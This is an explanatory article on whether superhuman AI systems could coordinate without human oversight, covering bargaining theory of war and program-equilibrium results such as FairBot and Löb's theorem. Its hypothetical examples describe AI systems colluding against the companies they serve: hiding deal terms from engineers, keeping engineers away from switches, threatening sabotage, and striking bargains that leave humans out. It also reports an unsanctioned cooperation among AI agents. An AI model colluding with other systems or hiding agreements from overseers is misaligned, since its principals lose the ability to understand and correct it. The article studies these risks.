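# Self-alignment among superhuman AI systems: whether they could coordinate with each other without human oversight

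## The question and the concepts it needs

Self-alignment among AI systems is a hypothetical process in which several systems, each more capable than people, settle without human supervision on a stable way of treating one another that all of them accept. Suppose that two rival companies each put an AI system in charge of their data centers, and that both systems want the electricity from the same new power station. They could split it, or either could try to take all of it by sabotaging the other's equipment, though a fight would wreck machinery that both need. The engineers at each company can read the messages between the systems, but they cannot tell whether an offer is honest, whether a threat is serious, or whether the final deal contains something they would object to if they understood it, so the outcome depends on the two systems.

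Discussions of such cases often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the systems would reach an agreement, whether it would last, and whether it would be good for people. The two systems might settle on an even split that collapses a month later, when one of them finds a way to draw extra power unnoticed. Or the split might hold for decades because both systems have agreed to keep the engineers away from the switches. A failure to agree is not obviously safer, since people would be exposed to the conflict. *Cooperation*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, says that AI systems seem to need cooperation to operate autonomously, but warns that making them cooperative is "not an unalloyed good". One risk it describes is that AI systems might come to favor each other over humans.

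### What the words mean

The phrase "self-alignment" has no settled definition. In machine learning, it usually refers to training methods that work by "letting a model supervise itself" (*Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, 2025). Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, had a language model write instructions to fit existing web documents, pick out the best pairs and train on them. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, went further by having the model make up the users' questions, write two answers to each, and judge which was better. Such work concerns a single model and the people it serves, not how two models with different owners would treat each other.

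In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) generally use *agent* for systems that are more autonomous, self-sufficient and goal-directed than ordinary software, though they acknowledge that the line is not always clear. An agent's *principal* is the person, group or other body it acts for. *Human oversight* means that people can see what an agent does, understand it well enough to judge it, and stop or correct it in time. The engineers in the power-station case can see every message but have lost oversight because they cannot judge what they see.

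An agent has *intent alignment* when it is trying to do what its principal wants, even if it fails through ignorance or bad luck. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) describe alignment as a "vertical" problem, between a machine and the human above it, and distinguish it from "horizontal" problems among several principals whose wishes all count. Solving the vertical problem can leave the horizontal one unsolved. If two companies each want all the electricity and their AI systems serve them faithfully, the systems will conflict too. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning agents with different actors does not prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge. Intent alignment therefore does not guarantee self-alignment. Nor is it required, since two systems that both ignore their makers could still reach an agreement with each other.

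*Coordination* means that agents fit their actions together, whether or not their interests conflict. It can fail even between agents with the same goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. In simulated traffic, the mismatched pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Systems that can talk beforehand should find this sort of problem easy, since one can announce a side and the other has no reason to refuse.

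*Cooperation* is harder, because it means reaching an outcome that is better for all the agents even though each is tempted to act otherwise. Dafoe and colleagues use the word more widely, for any joint improvement in welfare. *Collusion* is cooperation at the expense of a third party, such as the people the agents work for. German gas stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and investigators found that adoption had raised profit margins by 28 percent in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues class this as collusion. Nobody has to intend such a result, because a pricing program can learn from experience that undercutting its rival is unprofitable. To the agents, collusion may look no different from any other cooperation. Two systems that share the electricity and hide the terms from the engineers are cooperating, but they are also colluding against their companies.

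### Three small games

Game theorists reduce situations like these to tables. In the tables below, each row is a choice open to system A and each column is a choice open to system B. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, and a higher number means an outcome the player prefers. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Players can be stuck in a Nash equilibrium even when a Pareto improvement is available, and the **Prisoner's Dilemma** is the standard example.

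| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are 5 for defecting against a cooperator (the temptation), 3 for mutual cooperation (the reward), 1 for mutual defection (the punishment) and 0 for cooperating with a defector (the "sucker's" payoff). If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Each would get 2 more if both cooperated, but neither can bring that about alone. Taking turns exploiting each other would give each an average of 2.5 a round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation. Arms races resemble this game because each side would rather that neither armed, but would also rather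 arm whatever the other does. For the two AI systems, defecting could mean secretly drawing more than the agreed share of power.

The **Stag Hunt** takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here, if B goes for the stag, A does best to join in, and if B goes for a hare, A does best to do the same. The game therefore has two equilibria in which both make the same choice, and moving from hares to the stag is a Pareto improvement. The hunters may still settle for hares because each doubts that the other will come. Going for the stag has an expected value of 4 times the probability that the other hunter comes, while a hare is worth a certain 3, so A should go for the stag only if it is more than 75 percent confident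 in B. Disarmament is a similar problem when two states both truly prefer peace but each fears being the only one without weapons. Believable information about the other side would be enough to solve it. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, learning that the other player will cooperate only makes defection more rewarding, unless that cooperation depends on one's own.

In **Chicken**, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face.

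| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A drives on** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to drive on if the other swerves and to swerve if the other drives on. That gives two equilibria, one in A's favor and one in B's. There is also an equilibrium in which both drivers choose at random, each swerving with probability one third. Neither driver can do better by changing only its own odds, and they crash in four cases out of nine. Every other cell is a Pareto improvement on the crash, but among those three cells any change that helps one driver hurts the other. Both drivers want to avoid the crash but disagree about who should swerve. Military standoffs have this structure, and so would a dispute in which both AI systems threaten sabotage rather than accept the smaller share.

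Most conflicts leave some room for a deal. Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of games with two players and two choices each, which yields 144 distinct games when only the order of the players' preferences counts. In the overwhelming majority, the players have at least some interest in common. This is weak evidence of how often pure conflict occurs in real life, but they believe it is relatively rare there too. They add that a third player will typically give at least two of the players a chance to cooperate, "if only against the third player". If two of the players are AI systems, the third could be humanity.

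### One power or several

The importance of such games depends on how many powerful agents there are. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A *multipolar world* has several powerful AI systems, none of which can dictate to the rest. Inoue (2026), in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, discusses a further scenario from the Japanese alignment community, the *ecosystem*, in which AI systems, people and companies depend on one another, so even the strongest have some reason to take the others' interests into account.

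A singleton may be one dominant machine, but it may also contain many independent agents who pursue quite different goals. Bostrom writes that a democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a great many agents who have come to hold the same basic values. He also imagines a self-enforcing moral code whose followers give each other preferential treatment. Once enough agents have joined and can monitor compliance, it may be in the interest of the holdouts to join as well.

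A multipolar world might therefore not stay multipolar. If all the powerful AI systems made an agreement that bound them tightly enough, together they would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even though no one system had beaten the others. He thinks a singleton could end arms races and other contests that independent powers may be unable to stop. He also sees a danger, because if a singleton went bad, there would be no outside powers to overtake it, intervene, or take in the people who leave, as there are when a single state goes bad.

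### Where the question came from

Bostrom first proposed the singleton in informal remarks in 2002, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* treated singleton and multipolar outcomes as alternative futures. Most safety research has nonetheless concentrated on making a single system safe, as Hammond and colleagues point out. The idea that AI systems might coordinate with each other more easily than people do goes back to at least 2009. In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, set it out in a short online post, using the merging of two systems' goals as his main example. That year Hiroshi Yamakawa also asked, in *Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society*, whether a society of AI agents could keep the peace without human help. In 2020 Dafoe and colleagues proposed cooperation as a separate field of AI research. The unsanctioned cooperation of OpenAI agents in July 2026 gave theorists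 a real case to study.

Writers on the question disagree on nearly every part of it. Wei Dai expects AI systems to coordinate at lower cost and on a larger scale than humans can. Skeptics reply that software able to copy itself anywhere may easily break a promise and escape punishment, and that AI systems may have less in common with one another than people do. Hammond and colleagues allow that advanced systems might overcome human cooperation problems but still face harder ones of their own, much as adults can stop children from fighting and then fight among themselves. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Inoue considers cooperation for the common good among competing powers possible in theory but highly improbable.

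People also disagree about what to do. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges (2021) argues that aligning each system is not enough to prevent a catastrophic breakdown in bargaining, and that developers cannot safely leave the problem to the systems themselves. Others think that once each system is faithful to its principal, people can leave it to work out how to cooperate. Some expect AI systems to reach a deal that leaves humans out, much as the European colonial powers divided up other people's land while they kept fighting one another.

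## Why capable AI systems could still fail to reach agreement

Two AI systems that want the same electricity have a reason to settle, since a fight would destroy things that both need. The same reasoning applies to every dispute in which fighting wastes resources, yet companies go to court, unions strike and states go to war. Political scientists call this the *inefficiency puzzle*. Some people expect powerful AI systems to keep the peace because they would be too intelligent to destroy what they could share. This expectation depends on the assumption that intelligent parties never have a reason to fight.

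Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave the puzzle its standard form. Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1 that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, whoever wins. War is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B on average. A prefers peace if its share is larger than p − cA, and B prefers peace if A's share is smaller than p + cB. Both sides prefer peace if A's share is between those two values, an interval called the *bargaining range*. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war.

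Suppose that A would win a fight over the power station with probability 0.6, and that each system would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the electricity by fighting. Fighting is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and the remaining 0.2 is lost. Both systems would do better with any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the electricity. If one side were stronger, this range would move but not close. For example, if A's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9. Larger losses from fighting would widen the range.

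The argument rests on the assumptions that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible. Fearon considers these assumptions fairly undemanding. An explanation of a war therefore has to show what kept the two sides from finding a deal inside the range, or from trusting it. The fact that nobody was there to prevent the war, or that one side expected to gain from it, is not enough.

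### Hidden costs and hidden strength

Two systems could miss the range because they disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chance at 0.8 while B puts A's chance at 0.3, A wants at least 0.7 and B will concede at most 0.4. Game theorists usually assume that rational agents with the same information arrive at the same probabilities. On that assumption, a lasting disagreement must come from poor reasoning or from *private information*, which is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other doesn't. More intelligence can correct poor reasoning, but it doesn't automatically reveal what the other system is hiding. Systems trained by rival companies on different data may also start from different beliefs.

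Now suppose that both agree on A's chance of 0.6, but A does not know how much damage a fight would do to B. The damage to B is either 0.05 or 0.3, and A thinks the two equally likely. The damage to A would be 0.1, and A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. If A demands 0.65, B accepts in either case, because it expects at most 0.35 from fighting. If A demands 0.9, B accepts if its damage would be 0.3 but fights if it would be 0.05, which leaves A with 0.5. The larger demand is worth 0.7 to A on average, so A makes it and accepts a 50% chance of a fight. If they do fight, any share for A between 0.5 and 0.65 would have been better for both, but A made no mistake given what it knew.

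The risky demand is better only because A's losses from fighting would be fairly small. If they were above 0.2, the safe demand would be better. Fearon proves that, in a wide class of cases, if the side making the demand would have low enough losses from fighting, its best demand always carries some risk of war.

A could not learn B's costs by asking. If A demanded less from a B that claimed to have low costs, a B with high costs would make the same claim. B could try to prove its resolve by doing something a less determined system would not dare to do, as a state might by mobilizing troops. Such signals can be informative, but many are informative because they create a real danger of war.

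The bargaining procedure also matters. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the theory, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) point out that when only the costs are private, everyone would accept a division in proportion to strength. In the example, a mediator could propose 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and both would accept whatever B's costs were. But A expects 0.7 from making its own demand, so it has no reason to choose mediation.

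Hidden strength is a harder case because there may be no procedure that guarantees peace. Suppose two systems are dividing a prize worth 1, and each is secretly either strong or weak, with equal probability. A strong system beats a weak one nine times out of ten, two equals have even chances, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A strong system that does not know its rival's strength expects to win 70 percent of the time, so it wants at least 0.6. If both are strong, together they want 1.2, which is more than the whole prize. Asking each system about its strength before dividing the prize does not solve the problem, because a weak system would call itself strong to get a larger share. As Baliga and Sjöström explain, claiming the larger share has to carry some risk of war, or weak systems will claim it too.

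More intelligent systems would be better at working out what their rivals are hiding, but also better at hiding things themselves. Rival systems would both gain from a reliable way to prove how strong they are and how much they would lose in a conflict. But even an honest system might refuse to use it, because revealing how it plans to win could show its rival how to stop it.

### Promises that would not last

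Two systems that hide nothing from each other can still fight if one of them could not be trusted to keep a deal. Suppose the power station supplies electricity worth 1 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war now would get the electricity from both. A would win today with probability 0.9, but B is about to install better hardware, which would reduce A's chance to 0.2. Each side loses 0.1 if they fight, whenever the war happens.

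Fighting now is worth 1.7 to A (0.9 times 2, minus 0.1) and 0.1 to B. Peace would preserve the full 2, so both would be better off if A got 1.8 and B got 0.2. To give A 1.8, B would have to give up everything in the first period and 0.8 in the second. But by the second period B could get 0.7 by fighting, so it would leave A at most 0.3. Unless B can bind itself in advance, the best peace it can offer A is therefore worth 1.3, and A attacks even though both sides know all the numbers. As Fearon puts it, the declining side fears the peace that it will have to accept. A would attack even if it did not fear being attacked later. A less capable system that failed to foresee its own decline would not have attacked.

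A *credible commitment*, a promise that others have reason to believe, would solve the problem, and so would a slower shift in power. If A's chance of winning had fallen only to 0.7, B could have offered a peace worth 1.8, and A would have had no reason to attack.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition for parties that divide a continuing flow of benefits. Let MA(t) and MB(t) be what A and B can each secure by fighting at time t, let V be the value of the whole flow, and let δ be the weight that both give to the next period relative to the present one. If B is the rising side, bargaining breaks down when

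δMB(t + 1) − MB(t) > V − [MA(t) + MB(t)].

The left side is the increase in what B can get by fighting, and the right side is the loss both would avoid by not fighting now. In the example, with no discounting, B's gain is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, while the avoided loss is only 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. Whether the condition holds therefore depends heavily on how fast power shifts. If one training run could make the weaker of two AI systems the stronger one within weeks, they might face this problem more often than states do.

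A first-strike advantage produces a similar shift within a single crisis. In the one-period dispute, if A would win with probability 0.75 by striking first but only 0.45 if B struck first, and war has costs of 0.1 for each side, then A needs a share of at least 0.65 to refrain from attacking, but B will concede at most 0.55. Both would still prefer a fair split to a war in which neither struck first, but neither can trust the other to wait. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff, who both prefer peace to a gunfight but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help if the victim would not survive to retaliate. Powell shows that the mechanism is the same as in the two-period case, since a side that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first.

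Uncertainty about motives can make a first-strike advantage more dangerous. Suppose each system thinks there is a small chance that the other will attack whatever happens. Systems that would lose little from war may then attack to protect themselves. That raises the danger for systems that would lose somewhat more, which may attack as well, and so on. Baliga and Sjöström call this the *Hobbesian trap*. Under some assumptions every system attacks, although each would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack.

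Agreement can also fail when the disputed resource is itself a source of strength. Electricity lets an AI system run more hardware, so a system that wins a concession today could demand more later. If each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the weaker side can keep conceding and still do better than by fighting. The danger is a single concession that makes the other side much stronger, as when a state gives up a mountain pass. For AI systems, that might be enough extra electricity to train a much better successor.

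Powell describes another way the inability to commit can cause war, even without a shift in power. Rivals that cannot promise not to attack must keep spending on defense, but the winner of a war can stop. If each spends 10 percent of the total resources on deterring the other and war would destroy only 15 percent, at least one will prefer war, provided that both care enough about the long run.

Some prizes are hard to divide. If two systems dispute control of a single switch, sharing it may be worth nothing to either. Fearon thought that this could cause a rational war in principle but seldom does in practice, because the parties can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Powell goes further and treats indivisibility as a commitment problem. If A would win a war with probability 0.6, a lottery with the same odds is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is better for both than war because it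 avoids the losses from fighting. But if A loses the draw, it has nothing, while fighting is still worth 0.5 to it after those losses, so it will fight unless something makes the result binding. Greater intelligence would help the systems design the lottery, but it would not make the loser accept the result.

What transparency can achieve depends on which of the two kinds of failure is involved. According to Powell, most formal work on war had used models in which war comes from one side misjudging what the other would accept, so full information guarantees peace. But learning the truth makes war more likely if a side discovers that no offer it can credibly make will satisfy its rival, or that its rival demands more than it is willing to concede.

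### Demands that clash

Even with full information and binding promises, the two systems would have to choose among the deals that both prefer to war. In the first example, these run from 0.5 to 0.7, and A prefers 0.7 while B prefers 0.5. If A binds itself to accept no less than 0.65 and B binds itself to concede no more than 0.55, they will fight because of *miscoordination*, even though neither has deceived the other or broken a promise.

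The game of Chicken shows how two rational players can fail to reach agreement. With the payoffs given earlier, a driver who thinks the other will swerve with probability one half expects 2.5 from driving on and 2 from swerving. If both think this, both drive on and crash. Each made the best choice given its beliefs, but overestimated the chance that the other would swerve. Baliga and Sjöström quote an example from the economist Thomas Schelling in which two people bargain by letter. Each commits to a price by signing, but may sign before the other's letter arrives. If the two prices are incompatible, there is no sale.

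There is some disagreement about how serious coordination problems are. Fearon finds it farfetched that two states would fail to solve a Stag Hunt if coordination were their only problem, because they could just talk. This is convincing for a Stag Hunt, where both sides want the same outcome, but less so for Chicken, where talking lets each side announce that it will not swerve. If the advantage goes to whoever commits first, AI systems may also hurry to commit before they know what the other has done.

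### How complete the list is

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), a series of posts, applies this theory to AGIs, hypothetical AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level. Clifton's post in the series, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, lists every cause that could lead rational agents to an outcome that all of them like less than some alternative. "Rational" here means that an agent chooses whatever has the highest expected value given its own preferences and beliefs. The table gives the six causes, with an assessment of how greater intelligence would affect each.

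| Cause | Example | Would more intelligence remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information that a side cannot or will not disclose | A demands too much because it does not know B's costs | Only if it makes disclosure both possible and attractive |
| Inability to commit to cooperation | B cannot promise to forgo the use of its future strength | Only if it provides a way to bind future conduct |
| An indivisible prize and no way to randomize | Two systems want sole control of one switch | It would help them design a lottery, but not enforce it |
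| Settling for a bad equilibrium when a better one exists | Both hunters go for hares | Probably, if they can talk |
| Miscoordination | Each driver expects the other to swerve | Not by itself |
| Fear that a rival punishes cooperators | A refuses to cooperate in case B would attack it for doing so | Not necessarily, though the case seems far-fetched |

The argument that the list is complete starts with the case where every player knows all the relevant facts. Game theorists have shown that if these players can make *conditional commitments*, whose content depends on what the others commit to, and can randomize jointly, then any efficient outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself alone can be reached as a Nash equilibrium. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, the players must lack the ability to make such commitments or to randomize jointly. When players don't have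 full information, hidden facts can also make every equilibrium wasteful.

That leaves cases in which a good equilibrium exists but the players do not reach it. They may settle into a bad equilibrium, or they may misjudge each other's strategies and not be in equilibrium at all. If they misjudge each other, either each is aiming at a good outcome but their strategies don't match, or at least one has given up on a good outcome. Clifton thinks an agent would give up only if it held the odd belief that its rival would punish it for being willing to cooperate but not for refusing outright.

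The argument is informal and is said to cover all but "a few implausible edge cases". It looks sound for agents that each have a single set of preferences. Powell would classify indivisibility as a commitment problem, but this relabeling leaves the range of causes unchanged. A more serious complication is that a side in a conflict may not be a single agent.

In Powell's model, a state goes to war because the faction in power wants to stay in power. Suppose this faction takes 80 percent of whatever the state has, but only 20 percent if it loses power. It would keep power with probability 0.3 in peacetime and 0.9 after a victory. The state would win a war with probability 0.8, and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize. The faction can then expect about 47 percent of the original prize from war, but only 38 percent if the state gets the entire prize peacefully. No peace offer will satisfy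 the faction, even though the state as a whole would gain from a deal. The two factions cannot solve this between themselves because the opposition cannot credibly promise to share the gains from peace once it takes power. An AI system made up of many agents with different aims could have the same problem, which would not show up in an analysis that treated the system as one player.

*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular dispute ends in fighting is partly a matter of chance. The conditions therefore give reasons to expect some failures between AI systems, but they cannot be used to predict how many. Two systems could have private information and no way to commit themselves to an agreement, and still settle most of their disputes peacefully.

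### When an agent does not mind conflict

The cases so far assume that fighting is costly to both sides. An agent that values harming its rival has less to lose from a fight, even if the fight does just as much damage. Clifton's extreme case is pure spite, in which an agent acts as if its only aim were to make another agent worse off. Milder spite can also make agreement harder. In the one-period example, suppose that each system counts a loss to the other as half as good as an equal gain for itself. The bargaining range shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to about 0.57–0.63. If each counts the other's loss as equal to its own gain, the range shrinks to a single point, and neither gains anything from making peace.

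An *unforgiving* agent would rather punish a rival forever than accept any settlement but its favorite. Two unforgiving agents with different favorites behave as if they had made clashing commitments, though neither chose to commit. Risk-seeking agents also make conflict more likely, since they may prefer an even chance of getting all the electricity to a guaranteed half. Powell points out that such agents would still do better to draw lots than to fight, but they would again have to honor the result.

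AI systems could acquire such preferences in training. If developers keep the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent that gives up one point to make its opponent lose three will come out ahead. Evolutionary theorists have proposed a similar explanation for spite in animals. An AI system that infers its aims from human behavior could also copy human biases that lead to conflict, including ones that people would not endorse on reflection. Clifton considers extreme forms of these preferences unlikely, but mild forms matter because they narrow the range of acceptable deals, which makes every other cause of conflict more dangerous. There is no clear reason to think that intelligence would remove these preferences, since it helps an agent pursue its preferences but does not determine what they are.

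### Whether greater ability would be enough

Rational agents can still waste value, because a rational agent in the game theorist's sense maximizes what it expects to get itself, not what the two sides get together. A common objection is that if A and B can both see that war would destroy 0.2, they should be able to find some way of keeping it. But in the example with hidden costs, A expects 0.7 from risking war and 0.65 from playing safe, so avoiding the risk would waste less but leave A worse off. In the two-period example, A gives up 0.4 if it refuses to attack. Both sides would prefer that fighting were not worthwhile, but that preference does not change their incentives.

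A stronger reply is that intelligent agents might foresee these traps and build tools to escape them. They could let copies of themselves inspect one another and report back only what a deal requires, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton cites a result that an efficient equilibrium is always available to agents that can make commitments and can reveal information only if the other side has bound itself not to misuse it. For such agents, hidden information and broken promises need not lead to war. They could still miscoordinate, because each may have to commit before it knows what the other has committed to. Rules for handling conflicting commitments could reduce that danger, provided that both sides adopt compatible rules in time.

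Clifton and colleagues see three reasons why AI systems might fail to use these tools. The first is competitive pressure. A system might be able to build a more transparent successor, but its rival could get ahead if that took months. The second is the order in which abilities develop. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they could redesign themselves, examine a rival's inner workings or foresee the disputes they would get into. For a while, they might be no better than people at keeping promises and sharing information. Both problems are most likely early in the development of powerful AI and could fade over time.

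The remaining reason could also apply to very advanced systems. Some facts about a complex agent may have no short summary. If the only way to find out how hard a rival would fight is to run compute-intensive simulations of it in many situations, even a rival willing to disclose the answer may be unable to do so without heavy computation. It may also be hard to check that what the rival disclosed is genuine.

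Capable AI systems would not necessarily fight, but these obstacles show that general ability is not what prevents conflict, since the tools that would help are specific and may arrive late. Partial progress could even make things worse. Clifton gives the example of agents that get better at making credible commitments and so threaten each other more often, which could raise the total losses from threats that are carried out. If A could bind itself to sabotage B's data center unless it got 0.9 of the electricity, but still could not find out B's costs, it could make more credible threats without being any better at judging when to make them.

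## Cooperation between systems that can read or predict each other

A system that cannot trust a rival's promise might not need one if it could read the rival's source code, the instructions that determine what a program does. In the power-station case, system A could check how B will act instead of guessing. B's code could also make B's actions depend on what A's code does, which is a conditional commitment that A can inspect. Two programs that can read each other's code and condition their actions on it can cooperate even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

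Game theorists study this as a *program game*. Each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's code and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The payoffs are the same as before (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the other player if only one defects). A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

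### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named the idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). His solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma was a program that compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if they match and defects otherwise. Later writers call it CliqueBot. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee had already described such programs in the 1980s. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 3 each. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, because the remaining CliqueBot defects. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium.

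This is consistent with the earlier argument that defecting is better whatever the other player does, because that argument applies when the other player's move is fixed. In a program game, the other program reads a player's code before choosing its move, so submitting different code may also change that move.

CliqueBot's weakness is that it checks a program's text and ignores its behavior. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an example in an interview (Filan, 2026, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*). One programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and another writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two programs follow the same rule, yet they defect against each other. An extra space in one program would also cause defection. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable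 programs, but it would include only those the programmer had thought of. Two companies could agree on an identical text in advance, though this is hard to imagine for large AI systems that they build separately.

Tennenholtz also proved a *folk theorem*, a result that describes every outcome players can sustain in equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states it as two conditions. The payoffs must be feasible, meaning that some combination of the players' independent strategies produces them. Each player must also get at least its *minimax* value, which is the payoff from its best reply when the others choose strategies that make that payoff as low as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that value is 1, because the worst the other player can do is defect. To sustain an outcome, each program plays its part if the other program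 is the expected one, and otherwise punishes the other player.

Mutual cooperation meets both conditions, but so do many other outcomes, so systems that can read each other's code may still fail to cooperate or may settle on unfair terms. Suppose A's program cooperates 60 percent of the time and B's always cooperates. A gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 on average, while B gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. B has no reason to switch programs, because A's program would then always defect and leave B with at most 1. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium. The theorem rules out only deals that give one side less than the 1 it can guarantee itself by defecting. For example, one side can't always cooperate while the other always defects, because the cooperator would get 0.

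### Cooperating on proof

A better program would respond to what its opponent does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposed FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot looks for the proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express facts about computer programs. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

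What happens when FairBot meets another FairBot is harder to see. The first needs a proof that the second will cooperate, which seems to require a proof that the first will cooperate, and so on without end. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, resolves the circle. Write PA ⊢ φ for "PA proves φ", and □φ for the arithmetical statement that a proof of φ exists in PA. The theorem is:

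If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

In words, if PA can prove that φ would be true if it had a proof in PA (□φ → φ), then PA can prove φ. PA can therefore prove this implication only for statements that it can also prove outright, even though its proofs are reliable. If it could prove the implication for every φ, it could prove every statement, including false ones. When φ is a contradiction, the theorem gives Gödel's result that PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

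Let F be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and G the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The proof that both cooperate has five steps.

1. Each FairBot cooperates if a proof of the other's cooperation exists, so PA ⊢ □G → F and PA ⊢ □F → G.
2. Together these give PA ⊢ (□F ∧ □G) → (F ∧ G), where ∧ means "and".
3. Anyone who has a proof of "F and G" can get a proof of each part, so PA ⊢ □(F ∧ G) → (□F ∧ □G).
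4. Steps 2 and 3 give PA ⊢ □(F ∧ G) → (F ∧ G).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ F ∧ G.

A proof of mutual cooperation therefore exists. Both programs find it, and both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first obtained this result in an unpublished draft.

Löb's theorem rests on a sentence that refers to itself. Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Suppose that Ψ has a proof. Then PA proves Ψ and also proves that Ψ has a proof. Together these give a proof of mutual cooperation, so by step 4 both programs cooperate. This reasoning shows that if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is what Ψ means. The reasoning is therefore a proof of Ψ, so both programs cooperate.

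In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) posed a version of the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. Around 95 percent wrongly guessed that the programs would defect, mostly because they expected an endless regress.

Two FairBots are in equilibrium because an opponent can get FairBot to cooperate only by cooperating too. The opponent then earns 3, and otherwise it earns at most 1. The result also holds if the two FairBots come from different programmers, use different programming languages, and even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as those formal systems have enough in common.

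The result depends on which outcome the programs try to prove. Critch and his co-authors describe a program called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD cooperates by default and so looks friendlier than FairBot. The same argument, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, shows that both programs find a proof of mutual defection. Critch and his co-authors suggest that two human organizations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict that it will defect. More transparency would make cooperation between such agents less likely, because each may come to expect the other to defect, and that expectation could lead both to defect.

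### Whether to exploit an unconditional cooperator

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets a payoff of 3 when it could have gotten 5 by defecting. To correct this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove in PA that its opponent cooperates with it, and can prove in a stronger system, PA+1, that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot doesn't meet the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it.

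PA+1 consists of PA and the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to cooperate with FairBot, because it must first prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot does so because it finds no proof in PA that DefectBot will cooperate. Proving that no such proof exists requires ruling out that PA proves something false, which PA cannot do for itself. With PA+1, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, defects against CooperateBot, and never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

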